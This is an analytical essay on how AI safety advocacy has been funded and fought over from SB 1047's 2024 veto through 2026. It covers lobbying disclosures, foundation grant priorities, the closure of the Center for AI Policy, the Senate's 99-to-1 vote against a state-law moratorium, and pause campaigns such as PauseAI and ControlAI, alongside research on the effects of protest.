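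State lobbying reports don't show how much the two sides spent on SB 1047. California requires organizations that hire lobbyists to report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they worked on, but they don't have to divide the total among the bills. Legislators began that session with more than 50 bills on AI, and several of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed others too, so a large technology company's total is a poor measure of what it spent on this bill. Companies can also pay through trade associations, whose reports don't show each member's position. The sponsors' reports can also omit polls, research and open letters, which may not count as lobbying, and they don't identify the Action Fund's donors.

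Because of these gaps, supporters could not prove from the filings that industry had outspent them many times over, though the companies' size makes it likely. Opponents also could not prove that a few wealthy donors had financed the bill.

Opponents of SB 1047 found a possible financial interest among its sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill, which required outside audits, was before the Assembly, and critics accused Hendrycks of helping to create a market for his own product. He responded by giving up his shares, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their motives were equally pure by giving up their investments.

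Hendrycks was right that the investors had far more money at stake, but that did not rebut the charge against him, and he sold late, only after critics had complained. The bill's history is a better defense. The February text left outside audits to the developer's judgment, and a committee amendment in June made them a requirement. The sponsors may have encouraged the amendment, but their own first draft did not require audits. Hendrycks also advised Musk's xAI, so one of the sponsors had a connection to a frontier developer as well as to a testing company.

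### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote had been six short of the 54 needed.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a state might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether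 or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted a framework based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Newsom was right that the bill left a gap. A dangerous biology model that cost $20 million to train would have fallen outside it, and the state could not have lowered the cost threshold to catch it. But closing the gap would have meant covering more models, which the companies would presumably have fought harder. Regulating models by where people use them also works poorly for the harms in this bill, because someone planning a biological attack does not need to work in a hospital or a power plant. Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. He added in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, that the governor's staff had not raised these points while there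 was still time to change the text.

Supporters of the bill blamed the industry for the veto. Accountable Tech, a nonprofit, called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it showed the influence of a rich industry that wanted to keep regulators away. Newsom noted early in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly considering the economy. But he could have given in to lobbyists or feared losing jobs and tax revenue without their help. The Democrats in Congress who asked for the veto also made it politically safer, and some of them may have done more to persuade him than any company did.

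Whatever the governor's reasons, the legislative process favored the opponents. The sponsors had to win majorities in both houses and then the governor's approval, while the companies needed to prevail at only one of those three stages. This fits Baumgartner's finding that the side defending existing policy usually wins, regardless of spending. Some legislators may also have voted yes because they expected a veto, which is another reason to doubt Dickens's inference that advocates are close to a win.

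Newsom set up a working group of experts to advise on frontier models. A year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 but does not require outside audits or the ability to shut models down, and does not ban risky releases. This suggests that he objected to those provisions more than to regulating models by size.

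## Late 2024 to 2026: how much money reached advocacy

After the veto of SB 1047, advocates faced a longer campaign, and the biggest source of AI safety money had become more selective. In June 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly, Good Ventures announced that it would keep increasing its giving overall but would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and by default enter no new ones. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes being dropped, as Tremlett (2024) pointed out in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, so outsiders had to guess what the foundation would no longer fund.

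Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, said in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that he believed Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this was stifling Open Philanthropy. If so, advocacy would suffer more than research, because it makes enemies and attracts press coverage.

### Right-of-center policy work

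In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct some misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that most of the money went to training people and producing basic knowledge, because the size of the risks and the right remedies were still so uncertain. He also called policy work aimed at conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended such work to several funders.

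One reader noticed that Muehlhauser hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders, and he confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He described the boundary as fuzzy and said it might move. He thought this restriction shouldn't much affect what people did, because his team had looked for right-of-center opportunities for years and found only a few good enough to recommend. Other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, so he thought the shortage was of good proposals rather than money.

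A critic in the thread replied that this badly understated the change. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance meant much less money, whatever other donors said. He argued that founders who expected a refusal would not start conservative groups, and Open Philanthropy would then report a lack of opportunities. He also suspected that staff who had to stay on good terms with Good Ventures would come to underrate the grants it disliked.

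Muehlhauser denied the 95 percent figure. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, March 2025) reported that donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15 percent of the money in 2024, across all causes. The critic had therefore underestimated the total from outside donors, although he had wanted to exclude grants they would have made anyway. Much of the outside money was for a fund against lead poisoning. How much of it paid for conservative AI policy work is unknown, because Open Philanthropy's public database generally omitted grants from other donors.

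The critic's argument about founders is harder to dismiss, because a shortage of proposals is what one would expect if people had stopped proposing. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation, which it had supported in 2023. Losing these groups was awkward because Republicans were about to control both houses of Congress and the White House.

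Good Ventures later relaxed the limit. According to a 1 October 2025 update to *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants case by case. Open Philanthropy's staff did not think this was a huge change, because they were already finding other donors for such work.

### The Center for AI Policy closes

The Center for AI Policy, which had written a model licensing law, ran out of money in 2025. A commenter on its last appeal listed eight potential donors that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Its closure is the best documented case of an AI advocacy group failing to find funders, mainly because its director, Jason Green-Lowe, published letters from potential donors.

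The center had cost about $2 million, by Green-Lowe's figure, or just under $5,000 for each of its 406 congressional meetings if one counts nothing else the group did. It also held eight briefings that reached more than 150 staff, and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three offices accepted edits from the group to their draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. A former staff member who wrote about the closure admitted that nobody really knew what impact the group had had.

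The same staff member conceded that the center had hired too quickly. Some employees were poorly suited to their jobs, the team lacked technical expertise, and a restructuring only partly solved these problems. Two founding team members left early, including a co-founder in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe said the co-founder had found political change harder than he expected.

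In its final letter to the center, Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy thinking and called its lobbying record better than it had first believed, but still doubted the center's "political aptitudes". Open Philanthropy said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because gifts to them are politically sensitive and get worse tax treatment. It added that several advocacy groups were now doing great work and there were not enough donors to fund them all. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, also told the center that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

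These letters are hard to reconcile with the idea that good proposals were scarcer than money. Muehlhauser had been writing about right-of-center policy work, much of which a charity can do. But his own organization said that for lobbying groups, the shortage was of donors.

The reasons for the other refusals varied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn funds, had backed the center before. One of its reviewers now preferred other US policy groups, and another admitted to relying on what people in Washington said. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the center was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone. Among these reasons, the only objection to political advocacy in general came from another manager there, who had worked at the center until early 2024 and thought such advocacy unpromising.

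The commenter who listed the eight refusals argued that they were a warning, because funders often know things they can't say in public and a donor who steps in after everyone else has declined is probably making a mistake. That is sensible advice for a small donor, but if every funder follows it, a few early refusals can close a group whether or not it deserves to fail. The closure shows how hard it was for a group with real weaknesses to get funding, but it is weaker evidence about whether a better-run group would have been funded.

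### Counting researchers and advocates

The former staff member also estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety money went to advocacy. The estimate started from publicly listed grants, less than 2 percent of which had gone to direct advocacy, roughly the work that a 501(c)(4) does. Many funders keep political grants private, so the true share had to be higher. The former staff member was 90 percent confident that it was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field guessed 2.5 percent, or $20 million of the about $800 million spent each year.

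Both numbers are uncertain. The writer thought total spending could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy could have received as little as $4 million (1 percent of the lower figure) or as much as $300 million (15 percent of the higher one). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the main donors, lists gifts for 2025 that add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting. If 2.5 percent of that went to advocacy, the amount would be nearer $14 million.

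The other common statistic is the ratio of researchers to advocates. Green-Lowe reviewed public information on AI governance groups in the United States and found three researchers for every advocate, with fewer than 60 full-time advocates in all. His former colleague thought five to one was more realistic. A later post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, gives a ratio of 3.6 to one for AI safety in the United States.

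The ratio of researchers to advocates depends on how one classifies people who write reports for policymakers. The former staff member wrote reports that the center handed to congressional staff at briefings, and this work counted as advocacy. The same report from a think tank might count as research. With 180 researchers and 60 advocates, reclassifying one researcher in six as an advocate cuts the ratio from three to one to about 1.7 to one.

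Commenters also objected to counting only 501(c)(4) groups. One commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post that urges donors to switch from charities to lobbying groups, pointed out that charities such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US do advocacy too. The commenter thought nearly all of these charities were also short of money, so on this view the shortage had less to do with the tax code than with big funders' dislike of advocacy.

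Advocates still do not outnumber researchers in any version of the count. In the tobacco campaign, by contrast, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent nearly three times as much on state coalitions and a national campaign center as on its three research programs. But the foundation had little reason to doubt its goal, whereas AI funders are still unsure whether advocacy will help or do harm.

### Scores or judgment

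Green-Lowe blamed the funders' methods for much of the imbalance. He had spent five years helping to run federal homelessness grants in about 30 counties, and the law required written scoring for those grants. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. When he looked up the staff of five AI safety funders, he found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation, and four people with research backgrounds for every one with political experience.

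He wanted each funder to publish its criteria, weight them and score every application. Staff could still overrule a score if they wrote down why. He argued that people who decide by feel tend to favor work they understand, and most of these grantmakers had been researchers. Open Philanthropy's letter to him gave no scores or benchmarks. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected for $2 million, he might have refused the job or run the group differently.

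One funder who replied to Green-Lowe worried that advocates would hold pointless meetings if meetings earned points. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe gave counterexamples. That fund does score applications from −5 to +5 and funds those that average above a threshold, most recently 2.9, but each reviewer decides what the scores mean. Another manager had once liked the idea of estimating how much risk each grant would prevent, but had since concluded that such estimates were too unreliable to use. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but says that it weighs them "holistically".

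A funder can count apartments more easily than it can measure influence. The center would have scored well if funders had counted meetings, since it held 406, but almost every group in the field would have scored zero if they had counted only enacted laws. The center's best evidence was its edits to bills, which outsiders could not check. Scoring would therefore not have settled whether the center deserved the money or whether research deserves more than advocacy.

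Still, the funders were roughly following the advice of Teles and Schmitt, who wanted donors to judge advocates by reputation over many years. But a team with little political experience can judge the reputations of few lobbyists. Written criteria would at least have let outsiders see what "political aptitudes" meant.

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has since moved toward quicker decisions. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grants writes that a typical grant now needs one approval besides the grant investigator's. One $10 million grant, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

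### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical lab, was expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI $68 million over three. Coefficient's update lists no advocacy group among its big grants, but it mentions hiring Caleb Watney to lead AI policy work in Washington.

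Berger had explained part of this preference a year earlier. He called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing" and technical research increasingly fruitful, and regretted spending only about $50 million on technical projects that year. He also wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, since the original version of SB 1047 seemed to have mobilized some influential opponents. An advocate could instead conclude from the same year that a side losing to well-funded lobbyists needs more money.

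Few grants to 501(c)(4) groups are on record. *Stop donating to AI safety research* found one notable example in Coefficient Giving's database, $3 million in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. The post also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that the organization's main AI fund made in 2025. A commenter named five more recipients of at least $1 million each, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security, and the post's author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had missed them. As far as the author knew, all five were charities, so the correction shows that Coefficient Giving funded more policy work than the post claimed but adds nothing to the money for lobbying.

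The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's lobbying reports do not show spending on AI either. Legis1 linked the fund's 2026 lobbying payments to AI, but Kyle House Group (2025), the lobbying firm's own report for early 2025, shows the same quarterly fee and describes the work as advocacy on US foreign assistance. Three of the four lobbyists are the same in both years. Open Philanthropy's *Kyle House Group Aid Policy Strategy 2024* also describes a $900,000 contract with the firm for aid policy. The 2026 payments were probably for foreign aid too.

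Other funders differ a good deal in what they will support:

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Record on 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | $1 billion | One notable public grant, of $3 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | None listed publicly, though it lists few grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Several, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |

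The dollar figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which calls many of them best guesses. Its figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the organization's own because the two cover slightly different sets of grants. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview says it supported US policy advocacy in 2025 but doesn't say how much it gave or to whom. The Future of Life Institute received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. It has its own 501(c)(4) and seldom funds others, but it gave Encode a fairly large grant.

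The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to following the comparative-advantage argument. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, off-switches and speed limits on AI development, all of which would bind developers. But his fund is small, and according to the bulletin it will probably give about as much in 2026 as in 2025, while Coefficient Giving and Longview multiply their budgets. Unless those two change what they fund, the share of money that reaches lobbying groups may well fall.

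Some groups were no longer short of money by late 2025. A contributor to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* believed that the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on national security risks from AI, had enough for most of 2026. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Then Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave Public First Action its first $20 million, which equaled the former staff member's best guess for a whole year of AI safety advocacy.

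Donors who give a small share of their income have less reason than before to avoid lobbying groups. Since 2026, Americans have been unable to deduct charitable gifts totaling 0.5 percent of their income or less. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives away $15,000 saves no federal tax by choosing a charity, so giving to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group costs the same.

Industry still spends far more on lobbying than safety groups do. *Stop donating to AI safety research* compares more than $100 million in industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it calls the biggest safety group of its kind. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it sets one group against an entire industry and includes companies that lobbied on AI for reasons unrelated to safety rules. But $310,000 a year is below the Center for AI Safety's pace in late 2023.

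### The Senate votes 99 to 1

During this shortage, the companies lost the biggest congressional vote on AI regulation so far, when the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from President Trump's tax and spending bill. House Republicans had advanced the moratorium in May 2025. Some 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), and California alone had 20 laws and 30 proposals at stake. The Senate's version would have applied only to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Google and OpenAI had both expressed support for moving AI regulation from the states to Congress, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

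Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's laws on artists' voices and child safety online, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate. The deal would have shortened the moratorium to five years and allowed some state laws, provided they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A day later she abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

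The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists the moratorium's opponents, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders organized the Republican governors. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter opposing the moratorium. Parents whose children had died also appealed to senators, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

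AI safety advocates joined the campaign, but their funders had paid for little of this coalition. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators didn't need grants to defend their own powers. The Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Common Sense Media had their own supporters long before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. Nobody has published an account of what each group spent, so the safety movement's contribution could be larger than it looks, particularly in persuading individual offices. Most of the people who claimed or received credit for the victory were Republicans and state officials.

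The win was less secure than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once his compromise had collapsed. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that he blamed "outside interests" for the collapse. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, opposed the whole budget bill. If Blackburn had kept to the deal for another day, the Senate might have passed a five-year moratorium.

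The coalition was also blocking a change, which is usually easier than winning one. Later in 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill. The act had support from both parties but no network of governors behind it, and one company's opposition may have been enough to stop it.

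Most of the laws the states were defending concern deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination, children's safety and similar issues. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, so the largest AI safety funder has doubts about some of the laws that brought this coalition together. The coalition may be equally unenthusiastic about a bill that covers only catastrophic risks. Governors who fought for their own states' powers have no particular reason to back a federal licensing system, and several of the consumer groups would probably ask for rules on present-day harms in return for their support.

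## 2023 to 2026: pause campaigns and mass mobilization without large funders

Groups that want to halt the development of advanced AI, or that try to recruit the general public, have mostly had even less funding than the groups that asked Congress for audits and licenses, which struggled to find donors. The best known is PauseAI, which spent under $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Coefficient Giving committed nearly 600 times that amount to technical AI safety and related work in 2025 alone.

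### What the groups want and what they live on

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. It wants a binding international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. Even its strongest chapter, in France, had just over a hundred paying members.

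Most of PauseAI's organizers work unpaid. For 2026 PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, and his co-author wrote that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and would run out of money in October 2026. With $1 million to $3.5 million a year, they would hire regional organizers and start chapters in Asia, where PauseAI has none. The British chapter had no money beyond June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

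PauseAI US is a separate organization with three employees, led by Holly Elmore. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its volunteers ask Congress for a US-China treaty to halt frontier AI and for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. That bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing program before release. In *AMA*, an earlier appeal for donations, Elmore put the group's salary costs at $260,000 a year. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000, enough to cover those salaries for about nine months.

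Unlike most groups campaigning for a pause, the Future of Life Institute is wealthy. It called for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter and, in a 2025 statement, for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute is funded largely by Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, which Politico valued at about $665 million. The institute's *Finances* describes part of the gift as an endowment and rules out donations from Big Tech. Until 2026 its grants to protest groups were small compared with its wealth.

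The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent two decades on technical research before it turned to public campaigning. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. At the end of that year, the institute tried to raise $6 million, with Jaan Tallinn's fund matching the first $1.6 million. In May 2026 it proposed a treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek news report.

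ControlAI also wants an international ban on superintelligence, but it works mainly by briefing lawmakers one at a time and asking them to sign a public statement. It reported doing this in 2025 with fewer than 15 people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour count more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 public supporters, nearly all of them British. They estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of winning a ban, and $500 million about 30 percent. That is $5 million per percentage point with the smaller budget and about $17 million with the larger one. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* complained that a footnote attributed the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling". A donor can learn little from these estimates beyond how confident the staff are. Still, $50 million is only 5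 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

StopAI broke with PauseAI over tactics. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that StopAI's founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI and both favored civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. In September 2025 Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. The strikes got press coverage but no reply from either company.

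Trazzi then founded Stop the AI Race, which makes a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major lab to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). An executive could agree to this without falling behind a rival, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked about a collective pause.

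The newest group, Irreplaceable, launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group.

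Irreplaceable may have had AI safety money behind it. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article in the cryptocurrency press, found that the group was offering organizers $2,000 a week, close to what PauseAI hoped to pay a volunteer for a year. Irreplaceable names no donors. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the head of a fellowship program said the group originated there. These ties link the two organizations, but they don't show who funds Irreplaceable. They also don't show that the nurses' union is a front, since unions have their own reasons to fear AI.

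The marches began very small and have grown. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI UK held the February 2026 march in London jointly with Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. PauseAI UK marched in London again in November, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes marchers who feared human extinction.

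| Date | Place | Organizer | Turnout | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First protest | PauseAI | A handful | da Rui and Fournes |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Financial Express |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 | Financial Express |
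| October 2026 | San Francisco, one of 50 cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About 24 | KQED |
| November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | Zougla |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

### Why large funders held back

Some of the funders' reluctance is about the demand for a pause itself. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause if it were up to him. But he was unsure about a partial pause, because it might bind only the careful companies or be followed by a rush to catch up. He preferred that developers commit to stopping if tests showed that a model was dangerous. Campaigners answer that they want a treaty binding everyone, which would address the concern about careful companies but is much harder to achieve.

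Luke Muehlhauser gave a different reason in a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would probably kill everyone under anything like current conditions, and he wanted people who believed this to argue it loudly. He also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes.

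Muehlhauser's examples of such progress included government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, the companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. No mass movement asked for any of these, and none is a binding rule that limits what an American frontier developer may build. The safety policies are voluntary, the European code is an optional way of complying with a law, and the export controls bind companies that sell chips.

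Funders also worry about polarization. Berger and Oehlsen thought it would be a serious mistake for AI safety to become one party's cause, and most of Irreplaceable's partners are on the left. But protest groups need not lean left. PauseAI and ControlAI appear on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

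The fear of fringe association has some basis. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after it received an apparent threat from a person formerly associated with StopAI. PauseAI lists an association with violence among the ways its movement could fail, and promises to disown anyone who advocates violence. Less serious concerns matter to donors too. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's appeal said he would give nothing to either PauseAI organization as long as the two shared a name and Elmore personally attacked people in AI safety on social media. Another reader read her posts, liked many of them and was still considering a donation.

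The movement's aims might also drift. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. Another commenter relayed a worry that industry would capture any large movement and turn it toward rules that entrench the biggest companies. Supporters replied that this could happen to any campaign for regulation, including a quiet one. That is true, but a quiet campaign has fewer people to win over and can change its demands more easily.

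No funder has cited ties to AI developers as a reason for refusing to fund pause campaigns. Critics infer that motive from Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and from the marriage of its president to Karnofsky, who later joined the company himself. It may be relevant that the funder on record as backing PauseAI US takes no Big Tech money. But Tallinn had invested in Anthropic and still signed the 2023 pause letter. The question will matter more as Anthropic's employees give away more of their wealth. One prospective donor liked PauseAI US partly because he didn't expect it to receive Anthropic money.

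### The campaigners' case

Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting and no voter has asked her to. They say roughly this happened at their Brussels conference in February 2026, when the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. They argue that better briefings would not help such a politician, who needs constituents to write to her and remember the issue at the next election, and that think tanks cannot supply those constituents.

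A politician's aide told a volunteer in Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI, though surveys showed that about four-fifths of Australians were concerned about it. Skocpol argued that the climate bill had a similar problem, with insiders backing it but no organized members in the states.

PauseAI also expects some shocking event to make people briefly willing to act, and thinks only a movement that already has trained organizers could use the chance. On this view, funders who wait for the event will be too late.

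ControlAI shares much of this outlook but sees a different obstacle. Miotti and colleagues write that most lawmakers have never heard the risk explained, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win their support. In Canada, their best example, a single staff member with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and several parliamentary hearings followed.

The group's British results allow a rough comparison of the two methods. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, about 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. Its British supporters had also sent politicians over 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes roughly five to ten of the signatures to these emails, or at most one per thousand sent. Meetings clearly worked better, though emails may have made some lawmakers more willing to meet. But signing a statement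 is easy for a politician. The constituency that PauseAI wants to build would matter when a bill comes to a vote and industry lobbyists are urging politicians to reject it.

### What research finds about protest

Most studies of protest concern other causes and far bigger crowds. Andreas Madestam and colleagues, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), studied the Tea Party rallies of April 2009, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans. They compared places where rain kept people at home with places that stayed dry. Each additional protester led to roughly 7 to 14 additional Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress from districts with large rallies voted more conservatively. Neighboring places share weather, so the estimate is less certain than it looks, but it suggests that rallies can change politics as well as reveal existing opinions.

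Protest tactics matter a good deal. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less.

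A radical group can still help moderate groups in the same movement. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in two experiments with 2,772 people that moderate animal rights and climate groups gained support when a radical group used extreme tactics. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in surveys of 1,415 British adults before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, but the surveys had no comparison group, so other news might explain part of this small rise.

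If these results carry over to AI, StopAI's blockades probably reduced support for StopAI and may have helped PauseAI a little. The comparison only works if the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was decades old, while many people have never heard of either AI group and their names are easy to confuse.

There is little direct evidence about the effects of AI protests. Press coverage is easy to count but is a poor measure of opinion, and crowds of a few hundred are too small for the methods that detected the Tea Party's effect. The hunger strikes may have influenced employees who walked past them, but polls would not detect this.

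Polls show that most people like the idea of a pause. In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in favor, depending on the wording. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute has a stake in the answer, and few people will choose a survey option that means building something before it is safe. None of these polls measured what people would give up for a pause, such as cheaper medicine or an economic lead over China.

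### The backlash and the employees' letter in 2026

The biggest popular movement against the AI industry opposed its data centers. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 states and found that such opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers.

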